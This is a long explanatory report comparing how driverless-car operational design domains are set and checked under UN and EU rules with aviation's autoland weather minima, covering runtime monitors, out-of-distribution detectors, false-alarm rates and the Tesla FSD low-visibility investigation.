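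The UN forum voted on two texts in June 2026. UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26 also accommodates countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027 because of the United Nations objection period, although UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

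Global Technical Regulation 26 does not change any country's law by itself. Each country decides through its own procedures whether and how to adopt it, and the United States will almost certainly not copy it into its regulations, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is instead updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. China's representative, by contrast, told a UN meeting in January that a national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

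Under the January 2026 draft that Sidley describes, a manufacturer must describe the ODD in terms similar to ISO's taxonomy, covering geographic limits, roads, weather and light, and other traffic. The draft contains general requirements, such as that the car's driving must not cause a collision, but no quantitative ones. A co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service, and its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough).

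An official who receives the sample ODD under these rules therefore has to judge the manufacturer's argument for a minimum visibility of 50 metres, because there is no set limit to look up. That judgement takes more expertise than reading a gauge. Guidance on interpreting the rules should help, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption.

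A British paper from September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, raises unresolved questions about exits from the ODD, including when the system should deactivate after a stop and what the car should record. The agenda for a second round of drafting, with proposals due by January 2029, includes how manufacturers should describe an ODD. By then manufacturers will probably have written many ODDs in their own way.

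### Who chooses the limits

In the EU, the manufacturer defines the ODD and must justify its choice to the approval authority, as Ciuffo and colleagues explain. The authority then uses documents, spot checks and some physical tests to verify that the car is safe within the ODD, omitting any standard test scenarios that fall outside it. A manufacturer that excludes snow does not have to prove that the car can drive in snow, but must show that it recognises snow and stops. Widening the ODD adds conditions for which the manufacturer needs evidence.

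The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, told NHTSA that manufacturers have a strong incentive to define an ODD precisely, because a loose definition means more validation work. It saw no clear benefit in requiring more detail than ISO already does. The argument about precision is reasonable, but a precise limit can still be in the wrong place, like the 50 metres in the sample ODD. The incentive also depends on somebody demanding the validation, and the United States has no federal regulation for automated driving comparable to the EU's.

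A narrow ODD makes approval easier but the service less useful. Suppose that in the sample ODD's city, rain exceeds 2.5 mm/h for 2% of the year, or about 175 hours. If each shower lasts 20 minutes, the service faces more than 500 interruptions a year. A company that wants paying passengers therefore has good reason to widen the limit. This commercial pressure counters the temptation to exclude everything difficult, but it does not ensure that the company will stop widening the limit at the right point.

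EU approval tests have to confirm that the car does not disrupt traffic, for example by blocking a lane because it makes too many emergency stops of this kind. An authority could use this provision against an ODD so narrow that ordinary weather keeps stranding cars in traffic. The regulation does not define "too many", but the car has to record the time and position of every such manoeuvre and, where appropriate, the reason, so an authority could find out how often rain was the cause.

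The approval test nevertheless leaves out what happens to passengers when the car stands down. The European Commission defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher than with a human driver in comparable services and situations "within the operational design domain". If the robotaxi stays parked in heavy rain and a tired driver makes the trip instead, a crash on that trip does not count against the car or its ODD. A manufacturer can therefore pass the test with limits that make the roads as a whole less safe, provided the car performs well whenever it drives.

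Manufacturers have less freedom in defining the locations in an ODD than the weather conditions. Ciuffo and colleagues read the regulation as requiring evidence for the actual locations, however the manufacturer words the ODD. Adding a city means amending the approval and possibly doing more tests. A car whose written ODD fits Seville may not have been tested in Milan's fog. Once the authority has approved a location, however, the car's driving there should need no further verification tests.

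Under national law, local authorities may still require an operator to show how it will handle the conditions it can reasonably expect, as long as such requirements do not duplicate or contradict the EU approval. ISO calls the conditions at the place of deployment the "target operational domain" and recommends comparing them with the operational design domain (ODD) before deployment. If the ODD excludes weather that occurs there, the operator needs a plan for it.

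A city can also write its own limits. In ISO's example, a council buying an automated transport service specifies an ODD, the conditions in which the service must run. If the council of a rainy town asks for operation in rain of up to 10 mm/h, a manufacturer whose cars stop at 2.5 mm/h has to improve the system, offer replacement buses or lose the contract. This is one of the few arrangements in which the people affected when a service stops help to set its limits.

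Passengers have less influence and may not know the limits. The manufacturer must list environmental restrictions, such as "no snow", in the operating manual and give the manual to the vehicle's owner, the transport operator and the relevant authorities. The Commission does not require the manufacturer to give it to passengers or the general public. Someone who depends on a robotaxi to get to work might therefore learn about a 2.5 mm/h rain limit only when the car pulls over.

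## How aviation decides whether the autopilot may land

The EU's aviation rules, unlike its rules for driverless cars, give dozens of numerical weather limits for airliners landing in fog, and a crew can look them up before leaving the gate. The first fully automatic landing with passengers took place at Paris-Orly on 9 January 1969, according to Norden's *Automatic Landings in Daily Operation*, an article for Airbus operators.

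Autopilots that can land an aircraft are conventional software. Engineers wrote their control rules, and the autopilots neither learn from data nor interpret camera images. They usually follow two radio beams from the instrument landing system (ILS), a set of transmitters beside the runway. One beam gives the direction and the other the angle of descent, while a radio altimeter measures the height above the ground. Fog hardly affects these signals, but it stops the pilots from seeing the runway, and without that view they cannot check the autopilot's work or take over and land by hand. Airbus (2023) describes automatic landing as a way to land when visibility is too poor for a manual landing.

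### How far the pilot can see, and from what height

Suppose an Airbus A320 is approaching a European airport. The airport reports a runway visual range (RVR) of 200 metres where the aircraft will touch down, 150 metres at the runway's midpoint and 125 metres at the far end. RVR is how far along the runway a pilot on the centre line can see its markings or lights.

Instruments beside the runway send out light and measure either how much gets through the fog or how much the fog scatters. A computer then calculates how far away a pilot could see the runway lights, usually with Allard's law, E = I·e^(−σR)/R². I is the intensity of the lamp, σ is how strongly the fog dims light per metre, R is the distance and E is the light that reaches the pilot's eye. The runway visual range (RVR) is the distance at which E falls to the faintest light the pilot can notice.

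If σ is 0.03 per metre and the pilot needs 0.0001 lux, a lamp of 1,000 candelas is visible at about 190 metres and one of 10,000 candelas at about 250 metres. An airport can therefore raise the RVR by turning up the lights, without any change in the fog. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants pilots to know about this effect. Its *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018) also warns that an RVR value describes only one part of the runway, so in patchy fog the crew may see more or less than the report suggests.

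At the decision height, pilots must climb away, called a go-around, unless they can see enough of the runway or its lights to continue. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2237* (2021) sorts low approaches into three categories by decision height and runway visual range (RVR), and the US figures are almost the same.

| Category | Decision height | Lowest RVR, EU | Lowest RVR, US |
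|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 ft or more | 550 m | 1,800 ft (about 550 m) |
| II | 100 to 199 ft | 300 m | 1,000 ft (about 300 m) |
| III | Below 100 ft, or none | 75 m | 300 ft (about 90 m) |

The EU's legal definition of category III sets no minimum RVR. The 75-metre minimum comes from EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-SPA* (2022), in which the EU's aviation safety agency explains how airlines can comply with the law. The FAA treats its 300-foot minimum as equivalent to 75 metres.

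An airliner landing at 140 knots on the usual three-degree slope descends about 12 feet per second. A pilot who first sees the lights at 200 feet has about 16 seconds before touchdown, enough to land by hand. With an RVR of 75 metres, the pilot can see only about one second ahead. In category III, the aircraft therefore needs either an automatic landing system or a head-up display, which projects steering guidance in front of the pilot's eyes. According to EASA's manual on flying in all weathers (2024), the head-up display alone is sufficient only for decision heights of 50 feet or more. Landing with no decision height requires an automatic system.

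### What has to be in order before the approach

An aircraft cannot pull over, so the crew has to plan before departure for being unable to land at the destination. Under the EU rules, the captain may start the flight only if the forecast for the destination, any required alternate airport or both meets the planning limits. In flight, the captain may continue towards the destination only while the latest information indicates that the destination or at least one alternate is within limits. If the A320 cannot land in the fog, it should therefore have another runway to go to.

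Before starting the approach, the captain has to check that the chosen limits match the working equipment on the ground and in the aircraft, the aircraft's performance and the crew's qualifications. In the example, the checks might look like this:

| | What has to be in order | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Certified for this kind of landing, with the necessary systems working | Good for RVR 75 m |
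| Crew | Trained for this kind of landing and regularly checked | Good for RVR 75 m |
| Runway equipment | Radio beams of the right quality, lights, RVR instruments | Good for RVR 125 m |
| Airport procedures | Nothing on the runway or in places where it would disturb the beams | In force |
| Weather | RVR at or above the minimum, wind within limits | RVR 200 m, light wind |

The minimum for this landing is 125 metres, the highest of the three values for aircraft, crew and runway. The FAA compares these to the legs of a stool. If the pilots had trained only for 300 metres, the minimum would be 300 metres even with an aircraft certified for 75 metres, and the A320 would have to divert.

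The airline needs approval too, and must show the authority that it has suitable aircraft, trained crews, written procedures and a way to check that each airport is suitable. It must also carry out a safety assessment and choose indicators for monitoring safety afterwards. Like the maker of a driverless car, an airline works out its own limits, but it sets the minimum for each airport within published figures, using a method the authority has approved.

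Whether the autopilot may land depends on the runway as well as the weather. A radio altimeter measures the height above whatever lies below, so a ravine just before the runway can give the autopilot a misleading height above the runway. The FAA requires a separate evaluation for each aircraft type on runways with irregular ground in front of them. Until new rules took effect in October 2022, EASA required operational checks for every pairing of runway and aircraft type before low-visibility landings could begin. Airlines can now use earlier landing data or a desk study instead.

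Broken equipment on the ground can rule out an easier landing without affecting a harder one. If the approach lights fail, EASA does not allow a category II landing, because the pilots need to see those lights at the decision height. It still allows a landing with no decision height, because the pilots don't have to see the lights. If the standby transmitter for the radio beams fails, EASA allows a category II landing but not one with no decision height. Without a decision height, the aircraft depends on the beams all the way to the ground, and nobody can see well enough to take over.

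Some aircraft carry a third aid, an enhanced flight vision system, which shows the pilot an image from sensors such as infrared cameras. If the ordinary minimum visibility is 550 metres, the system can reduce it to 350. EASA used to allow all such systems the same reduction of about a third, whatever the weather. Manufacturers of newly certified systems have to state how well each one performs in different kinds of weather, and the flight manual usually gives the permitted reduction for each kind. Visibility alone is a poor limit for a sensor, because two fogs that look equally thick to the eye may affect an infrared camera quite differently. A driverless car's fog limit has the same weakness if it is set only as a visibility of 50 metres.

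### The approach ban at 1,000 feet

The A320 descends with its autopilot following the beams. The EU's approach ban applies at 1,000 feet above the airport, about 80 seconds before touchdown. If the reported RVR is below the minimum, the aircraft may not continue the approach below that height, whatever the pilots think of the fog. In that case, they climb away and either wait for an improvement or fly to the alternate.

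In the United States the ban applies earlier, at the final approach fix, which is usually several miles from the runway. Airline pilots may not continue past it unless the latest official report meets the minimum, although the FAA allows some exceptions.

The two systems also differ in which RVR reports must meet the minimum. EASA uses the value at the touchdown point and treats the other two as advisory, though it recommends minimum values for them if the pilots will steer by hand on the runway. For category III, the FAA requires both the touchdown and midpoint values to meet the minimum. If the A320's minimum were 175 metres and the RVR were 200 metres at touchdown and 150 at the midpoint, the EU rule would allow the approach but the US rule would not.

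EASA guidance for non-commercial flights, which sonicbum quotes in the pilots' forum thread *Mid and end RVR*, allows the crew to continue the approach if the fog thickens after the aircraft has passed 1,000 feet. The US rule for commuter and charter operators in the eCFR, the online federal code, is stricter and allows pilots to continue after a worse report only under listed conditions. EASA also lets the captain decide whether to continue if the airport announces a ground equipment failure when the aircraft is already below 1,000 feet.

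The ban makes crews decide early, when climbing away is easy, even though fog matters most near the ground. RVR in patchy fog can jump between one report and the next, so a rule that applied continuously would make crews abandon approaches at very low heights because of a reading that might recover in seconds. Later, at the decision height, the pilots check again, based on what they can see. A driverless car's rain limit can include a duration to allow for brief changes, while aviation ties the decision to a place on the approach, which works because every landing passes through it.

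The drawback of the ban is that a crew with a minimum of 175 metres and a reported visibility of 170 must abandon the approach, even if the touchdown zone is clearer than the instrument suggests. But without the ban, crews could always descend to the decision height to have a look, and some would be tempted to go a little further. When a landing has no decision height, there is no later visual check, so the ban is the last point at which reported visibility alone can stop the approach.

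### Below the alert height

How the crew responds to a failure in the aircraft depends on its landing system. When a *fail-passive* system fails, the aircraft stays on its path and in trim, but the autopilot cannot finish the landing. A *fail-operational* system can lose one part and still land the aircraft. It may have two autopilots that each monitor themselves, so that one remains if the other fails, or three that compare their results, so that the remaining two can still check each other.

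For an aircraft with a fail-operational system, the airline sets an alert height of at most 200 feet, which the FAA must approve. If a redundant part fails above that height, the crew must go around, but if it fails below, the aircraft can continue and land using the remaining parts. The same applies to failures in the relevant ground equipment.

Suppose the alert height is 100 feet and one of the A320's two autopilots fails at 90 feet. The other has to work for about seven more seconds in the air and perhaps 30 on the runway. If such an autopilot fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance that it fails in those 37 seconds is about one in 100,000. Landing is safer if a go-around from 90 feet carries a greater risk than that, and it may well, because the engines need time to reach full power and the aircraft keeps sinking before it climbs.

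At 900 feet, the remaining autopilot would have to work for about 100 seconds, and the chance of a second failure would be nearly three times as high, though still small. The risk of going around changes more, and is much lower with 900 feet of air below the aircraft. Because that risk rises as the aircraft descends, under the withdrawal rule a fault may justify withdrawal at 900 feet but not at 90.

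The rules do not settle whether continuing or going around is safer in every case. The FAA requires category III aircraft to be capable of a safe go-around from any height down to touchdown, after any failure that is not extremely improbable. It does not require airlines to order their crews to continue after a failure below the alert height, and pilots remain free to climb away. Continuing is acceptable below that height, and the invented figures illustrate why it would often be preferable.

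Fail-passive systems do not have this option. After a failure, a go-around is required at any height, unless the pilot judges that continuing is safer. EASA's certification rules allow a fail-passive system to lose its ability to land automatically below the decision height in up to one approach in 1,000. That would be far too often if nobody could see the runway. For a fail-operational system, a total loss below the alert height has to be "extremely remote". The denser the fog, the more redundancy EASA requires:

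| Decision height | Landing system | Steering on the runway after touchdown | Lowest RVR, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 99 ft | Fail-passive, or head-up display | No automatic system needed | 175 m |
| Below 50 ft, or none | Fail-operational | Fail-passive | 125 m |
| Below 50 ft, or none | Fail-operational | Fail-operational | 75 m |

The FAA bases its nearly identical figures on what a pilot has to see to check the autopilot or take over from it. With 600 feet of RVR (175 metres), a pilot at a decision height of 50 feet can see just enough to confirm that the aircraft will touch down in the right place, but not enough to land by hand without guidance. With 400 feet (125 metres), the pilot can keep the aircraft straight on the runway if the automatic steering fails. Fog that thick would not by itself prevent the autopilot from landing.

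The lowest visibility limit, 300 feet, exists mainly because pilots need to see to taxi. An aircraft with a fully fail-operational landing system, the best in service, can touch down and slow down without any view of the runway. The pilots then have to find the turn-off and taxi to the gate, and the FAA regards 300 feet as about the minimum visibility for doing that.

The pilots' job during the landing also depends on the type of system. With a fail-passive system, EASA expects them to check by eye that the aircraft is over the centre line and not drifting sideways, and to go around if it is outside set limits. It does not expect them to spot faults in the autopilot, which its built-in monitors do better. With a fail-operational system that also steers on the runway, EASA does not consider it necessary for pilots to check sideways position. In the example, the A320 touches down on two autopilots,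 steers itself along the centre line and slows to taxiing speed before the captain takes over.

### Fog for the autopilot, crosswind for the pilot

Strong wind can rule out an automatic landing and leave the landing to the pilot. IVAO's *Airbus 320 Limitations*, a page from a flight-simulation network, lists automatic-landing limits for the A320 of 30 knots of headwind, 20 of crosswind and 10 of tailwind. A contributor to *Autoland* (2002), a thread on the forum PPRuNe, gave the same figures. Neither source is an official document, and IVAO tells readers to check their own manual.

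Pilots can land the aircraft in much stronger wind than the autopilot can. A manual notice from the virtual airline BAVirtual gives 38 knots, including gusts, as the highest crosswind demonstrated for landing the newer A320neo. IVAO's basic limit for an automatic landing in that version is again 20 knots. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because the FAA allows crews to apply some automatic-landing limits to the steady wind alone and use their judgement about gusts.

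For an A320 with both systems working and a well-equipped runway, these figures lead to four results:

| | Light wind | 25-knot crosswind |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | Pilot or autopilot may land | Only the pilot may land |
| RVR of 150 m | Only the autopilot may land | Neither may land |

The limits in this table make sense only as separate judgements about what the autopilot and the pilot can each do. The autopilot can land in fog but not in a strong crosswind, while the pilot can land in the crosswind but not in the fog, so no single ranking of the weather from mild to severe could produce these limits. When fog and a strong crosswind come together, the aircraft has to go to the alternate, although each condition would be acceptable alone.

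A company that runs driverless cars could use the same approach, asking for each condition whether the car or its replacement copes better. The answer may differ between fog and ice. The comparison is easier in a cockpit, where the replacement is a trained pilot who is already in the seat. For a robotaxi, the replacement may be a tired driver, a bus or a long wait.

The contrast is less sharp on some other aircraft. In the 2002 thread, a pilot gave the crosswind limit for automatic landing in the Boeing 737-300 as 15 knots, or 10 in category II or III. A Boeing 777 pilot on PPRuNe (2007) wrote that his manual allowed landings in 40 knots of crosswind, and that the 25-knot limit for automatic approaches applied only in category II or III. If so, the 25-knot limit applies when fog prevents the pilot from taking over, and the autopilot may land in stronger crosswinds in clear air.

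An autopilot with a wind limit of 20 knots might still land safely at 21. In PPRuNe's *Autoland wind limitations* (2023), an anonymous contributor who had worked on certification recalled that the limits for those systems were the strongest winds met in test flights, and that testers had trouble finding suitable airports with enough wind. This is only one person's recollection, and limits can also draw on simulation. Airbus, for example, completes the full assessment in a simulator once test flights have validated the simulator. But if the recollection is typical, part of the gap between the pilot's and the autopilot's wind limits reflects a lack of evidence about the autopilot. Staying within such a limit is still reasonable, since nobody has shown that the system works beyond it.

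Reported wind can also be inaccurate. According to a report on crosswind landings, summarised by another contributor to the 2007 thread, the crosswind at touchdown can differ by 10 knots or more from a reported 15. An A320 crew that hears "15 knots" may therefore meet 25. The FAA treats wind differently from visibility. If a report exceeds the wind limit during the approach, the crew may continue, but before touchdown it must either receive a new report within limits or determine for itself that the wind has dropped. A crew can judge the wind from its instruments and the aircraft's drift during the descent, but it has no comparable way to measure the RVR in dense fog.

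### When part of the system has learned from data

The landing limits depend on engineers being able to work out the software's behaviour from its design. A component trained on examples, such as a camera system that recognises runways, is harder to certify this way because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. Under EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning, the manufacturer should define the learned component's operational design domain, a term also used in the rules for cars, and show that the training and test data cover it.

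The guidance also says that the system should check during flight whether its inputs remain within the range and distribution for which the manufacturer has established its performance, and should alert the crew when they do not. If a runway camera's image showed a kind of fog that was absent from the training data, the brightness of each pixel could still be normal, and a check on ranges alone would then miss the problem. In November 2025 EASA proposed similar but more formal specifications for systems that assist people or work with them.

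The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety is more general. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, and favours introducing AI step by step. The distinction matters for operating limits because engineers can test a finished system against a fixed crosswind or visibility limit, but a system that changes in service may no longer behave as it did in the tests used to set that limit.

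Redundancy also offers less protection here. Comparing the results of three autopilots can reveal which one has failed, but three copies of the same learned camera system would probably misread an unfamiliar fog in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the error. Detecting it requires a check on the conditions themselves, or a second system that works on a different principle.

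## How a system finds out that conditions have exceeded its limits

A limit on rain or visibility is useful only if the car can detect when conditions have passed it. Engineers call the component that checks this during operation a runtime monitor. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) examines automated trucks that run between freight hubs, and it treats exits from the operational design domain (ODD) as inevitable on open roads. To argue that a truck handles an exit safely, its maker has to show that the monitor classifies each condition correctly and detects from those values when the truck has left its ODD. The second step is usually easier, because software can readily compare a visibility of 45 metres with a limit of 50 but may not have an accurate visibility value to compare.

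### Rain, light and grip

Many cars already have a rain sensor for their automatic wipers. A lamp behind the windscreen shines infrared light into the glass at an angle. Dry glass reflects nearly all of it back to a detector, while raindrops let some escape. The sensor responds within a second or so, but it measures the water on only a few square centimetres of glass, and spray from a lorry has the same effect as a shower. Converting its signal to a rainfall rate in millimetres per hour requires a calibration, which wind, the car's speed and dirt can make inaccurate.

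Defining the limit as an average also adds a delay. The sample ODD permitted rain of up to 2.5 mm/h, averaged over five minutes. If rain of 30 mm/h starts suddenly after a dry spell, the average passes the limit after 25 seconds. At 5 mm/h, it takes two and a half minutes.

Light is easier to measure, because a light sensor gives a reading in lux almost at once. But a minimum of 5 lux protects only against darkness. When a low sun shines straight into a camera, the light is well above that minimum, but the camera may still be unable to make out the car in front.

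Grip is harder to measure because a car can confirm only as much of it as it is using. Braking gently at 1 metre per second squared shows only that the friction coefficient is at least 0.1, which can be true on ice as well as on dry asphalt. The cautious wet-road braking used earlier, 4 metres per second squared, needs a coefficient of about 0.41, and the only sure way to confirm that much grip is to brake that hard. The car can estimate grip earlier from small differences between wheel speed and road speed, but with much less certainty. It detects a slipping wheel within a fraction of a second, but by then it is already on the slippery stretch. A thermometer can give an earlier but much cruder warning of possible ice.

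### Blocked cameras, scattered laser pulses and sensors that disagree

A sensor can also check the quality of its own data. When a car is moving, nearly everything in the camera image should change, so a dark patch that stays in the same place for several seconds is probably dirt on the lens. A loss of sharp edges across the whole image suggests condensation or fog, although a road under fresh snow also has few sharp edges.

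These checks need adjusting once the system is in use. In April 2026, the US regulator NHTSA ended its investigation of a Tesla feature for moving the car remotely, after a series of software updates. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), the updates aimed to improve detection of blocked cameras and reduce errors caused by snow or condensation.

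Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. A pulse that hits a raindrop 3 metres away comes back after 20 nanoseconds, and one that hits a van 90 metres away comes back after 600 nanoseconds. In heavy rain the lidar therefore records a scatter of short-lived points close to the car and fewer points far away. Software can count both and estimate how bad the conditions are within a few sweeps, usually in under a second. But an empty road and a lidar that has lost range look alike, because in both cases no pulses come back from 100 metres. If a map shows a large building 100 metres ahead and no pulses come back from it, the lidar has probably lost range.

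Comparing different kinds of sensor can reveal problems that a self-check misses. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog barely weakens them. Fog strongly scatters visible light and lidar pulses because their wavelengths are far smaller than the droplets. If the radar detects a vehicle 90 metres ahead and the camera doesn't, the software can detect the mismatch within a few images. It still has to work out which sensor is right, since radar also detects phantom obstacles, for example from a metal bridge. The comparison shows no mismatch if both sensors miss the vehicle or the road is empty. Agreement between a camera and a lidar is weak evidence of good conditions, because fog shortens the range of both.

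### Detecting images unlike the training data

The checks described so far each look for a particular problem, such as rain or dirt. An unfamiliar-input detector (researchers say "out-of-distribution detector") instead measures how much the current input differs from the software's training data. Bad weather is often unfamiliar in this sense. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* points out that clear daytime scenes dominate the large driving datasets that developers commonly use for training.

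One such detector uses a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the training data as a sum of bell curves:

1. Run clear-weather images through a neural network and record the features of each one, which are numbers the network computes on the way to its answer.
2. Fit a mixture of bell curves to those features, p(x) = Σ πₖ·N(x; μₖ, Σₖ), where πₖ, μₖ and Σₖ are the weight, centre and spread of curve k.
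3. Give each new image the score s(x) = −ln p(x), which is high when the training images contained little like it.
4. Choose a threshold that only a small share of fresh clear-weather images exceed, say 2%.
5. Raise an alarm when an image scores above the threshold.

Suppose a detector uses only one feature, contrast, and gives higher scores to images whose contrast is less common among clear images. The clear images form two equally common groups, narrow streets with an average contrast of 4 and motorways with an average of 8, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.7 then flags 2% of clear images. A normal motorway image with a contrast of 7.5 scores 1.7. Dense fog that cuts the contrast to 1 raises the score to 6.1 and triggers the alarm. But haze that reduces a motorway's contrast from 8 to 5 gives a score of only 2.1, because the hazy motorway now resembles a clear narrow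 street. Real detectors use hundreds of features, which makes such coincidences rarer but still possible.

The calculation is fast enough, at a fraction of a second per image, but its accuracy is a problem. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) reports results for a Gaussian mixture model at three fog densities. In the table, β is the share of light that the fog removes per metre, and the visibility is roughly 3/β.

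| β | Approximate visibility | AUROC | False alarms when the detector catches 95% of foggy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 60.5% | 92.3% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 70.3% | 84.6% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 88.2% | 47.8% |

AUROC is the probability that a random foggy image scores higher than a random clear one, so guessing would score 50%, and 88.2% looks respectable beside that. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which compares such detectors for software that learns by trial and error, points out that a detector in service runs at one threshold, where every false alarm matters. It found several detectors whose AUROC was useful for some kinds of anomaly but whose overall results at a working threshold were weak. A detector with no information would flag about 95% of clear images to catch 95% of foggy ones. In the thinnest fog, the mixture model barely improves on that, and even in the thickest it flags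 nearly half of all clear images.

A car that can see for 600 metres has no reason to stop, so the thin-fog result shouldn't count heavily against the detector. The sample robotaxi's 50-metre limit corresponds to a β of about 0.06, three times the value for the densest fog in the table, and detection would presumably be better there. The result is still a warning against equating "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". Familiar conditions can also be unsafe, since snow will register as familiar to software trained on thousands of snowy images, even where the car cannot brake on it. This kind of detector and the check on operating limits therefore can't replace each other. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tries to bring together the different kinds of monitor, using camera-guided aircraft landing as its test case.

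The three densities match those of Foggy Cityscapes, a set of clear street photographs to which researchers added artificial fog. Collections of photographs taken in real fog are small. Foggy Driving, one that Taylor lists, has 101 images. If a detector caught 96 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%, which is too wide a range for setting a safety limit.

An engineer can't easily tell why a mixture model raised an alarm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) proposes a monitor that learns readable rules about when an object detector is reliable. One rule might be that detection is poor if rain is heavy and the object is far away. The rules are "fuzzy", meaning that rain can count as heavy to a degree of 0.7 instead of being either heavy or not. An engineer can compare these rules with the written ODD and put them in the safety case, though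 the rules still depend on a good measurement of the rain.

### Warnings and maps

The car's sensors measure only what is within their range. Weather services, road authorities and other vehicles can provide information about a street the car has not reached, though with a delay. A weather radar typically takes several minutes to complete a scan, and a car at 60 km/h covers 5 kilometres in five minutes. The radar also measures rain in the air over a wide area, which is a poor guide to how much water has collected under one bridge. An official warning may cover a county for half a day.

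Maps record features that change slowly, such as steep hills and underpasses that tend to flood, but they show the effects of today's weather only if somebody updates them. If another car in the same fleet has reached a flooded street and recognised the flood, it can report it within seconds. These sources are too coarse to determine on their own whether a particular car should stop on a particular street, but they can make the car's own alarms far more credible.

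### Why four alarms in five can be false

Suppose that conditions exceed a car's limits in one hour out of 200. Its monitor catches 95% of those hours and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others, which is far better than the fog detector above. Over 20,000 hours of service, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits exceeded | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Within limits | 398 | 19,502 | 19,900 |

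Of the 493 alarms, 398 are false, or about four in five. Acceptable hours outnumber unacceptable ones 199 to 1, so even a monitor with a small error rate can raise more false alarms than true ones. If the mixture model's 47.8% false alarm rate on images also held for hours, there would be about 100 false alarms for every true one.

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. It raises the probability that conditions have exceeded the limits from 0.5% to 19%, and in the earlier example of the car that might have mistaken a cloudburst for rain, stopping was better once that probability passed about 4%. The absence of an alarm is also informative, because conditions are beyond the limits in only about one of every 3,900 hours without an alarm.

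False alarms reduce the car's availability. If it stands down for an hour at each alarm, it loses about 2.5% of its service time, five times as much as it would with a perfect monitor. A fleet of 500 cars that each run 20 hours a day would have about 200 false alarms daily. These would come in clusters, since one bank of mist can set off the alarm in every car in a district.

False alarms also erode trust. A driver who has looked up four times and found a clear road will probably be slower to look up the fifth time. A driverless car's software responds to every alarm the same way, but the staff who set the alarm threshold will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, because false alarms strand passengers every day while a missed hour of fog usually passes without a crash. If the monitor's scores in good and bad conditions follow normal curves with the same spread, adjusting the threshold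 so that half of all alarms are true would lower the detection rate from 95% to about 86%, and the car would miss nearly three times as many bad hours.

More evidence is a better remedy than a higher threshold. If conditions exceed the limits in one hour out of ten during a fog warning, 84% of the same monitor's alarms in that period will be correct. The company could also require two monitors to agree. If each had the error rates above and their errors were independent, 92% of joint alarms would be correct, and the pair would still detect 90% of the hours when conditions exceed the limits. Two monitors that use the same camera will not have independent errors, but the errors of a camera and a rain sensor might be closer to independent.

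### Water of unknown depth

Some limits concern a quantity that no sensor on the car measures well, such as the depth of water on a road. The robotaxi in San Antonio detected the floodwater and slowed before driving on, but detecting water does not establish how deep it is. A camera records the surface and its reflections. Lidar pulses and radar waves that strike still water at a shallow angle mostly bounce away from the car. The car can measure drag once its wheels are in the water, but by then it may be unable to get out.

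The software can try to estimate the depth of floodwater from a map of road heights. If the road into an underpass slopes down at 5% and the water begins 10 metres before the lowest point, the water at that point is about half a metre deep. An error of 2 metres in locating the water's edge changes the estimate by 10 centimetres, which may determine whether the car gets through or stalls. The method also assumes that the flood has not washed the road away. If another vehicle is already in the water, the software can make a useful second estimate from how far up that vehicle's wheels the water reaches.

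When a car cannot measure the depth of water, the manufacturer can instead base the limit on something the car can detect, for example by forbidding it to enter water that covers the full width of its lane. That rule is safe, but it causes more false alarms, because the car will also refuse to enter a film of rainwater one centimetre deep.

### Fog that thickens after the check

A reading can be correct when it is taken but out of date by the time the car acts on it. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) examines the same problem in software agents, such as programs that transfer money. A program checks that the rules allow an action, an outside event changes the situation so that the rules would now forbid it, and the program acts on the earlier check. The paper proves that no improvement to the rules can prevent this sequence if outside events can occur between the check and the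 action and the program can neither block nor foresee them. The remedy is to make the check and the action one indivisible step, for instance by locking an account while the transfer goes through. Referring the question to a supervisor does not solve the problem, because the situation may change before the supervisor's approval takes effect.

Nobody can hold the weather constant, so a car needs a safety margin. Suppose a robotaxi drives into a fog bank at 60 km/h and visibility falls by 10 metres every second. Its monitor averages several readings to avoid reacting to a single wisp of mist, which delays the result by two seconds. When the monitor reports 50 metres, the limit in the sample ODD, the real visibility is only 30 metres. The car needs 43 metres to stop, so if a stalled van comes into view at that moment, the car will hit it at about 37 km/h.

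To respond when the real visibility is 50 metres, the monitor would have to raise its alarm at a reading of 70, which is the limit plus the amount visibility falls during the delay. In steady fog with 60 metres of visibility, that setting would stop a car that is within its limits. A shorter averaging period reduces the delay but causes more false alarms from wisps of mist.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

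The fullest public record of a monitor that may have failed in this way comes from an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, supervised FSD is only a driver-support system (Level 2). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, dated 17 October 2024, lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

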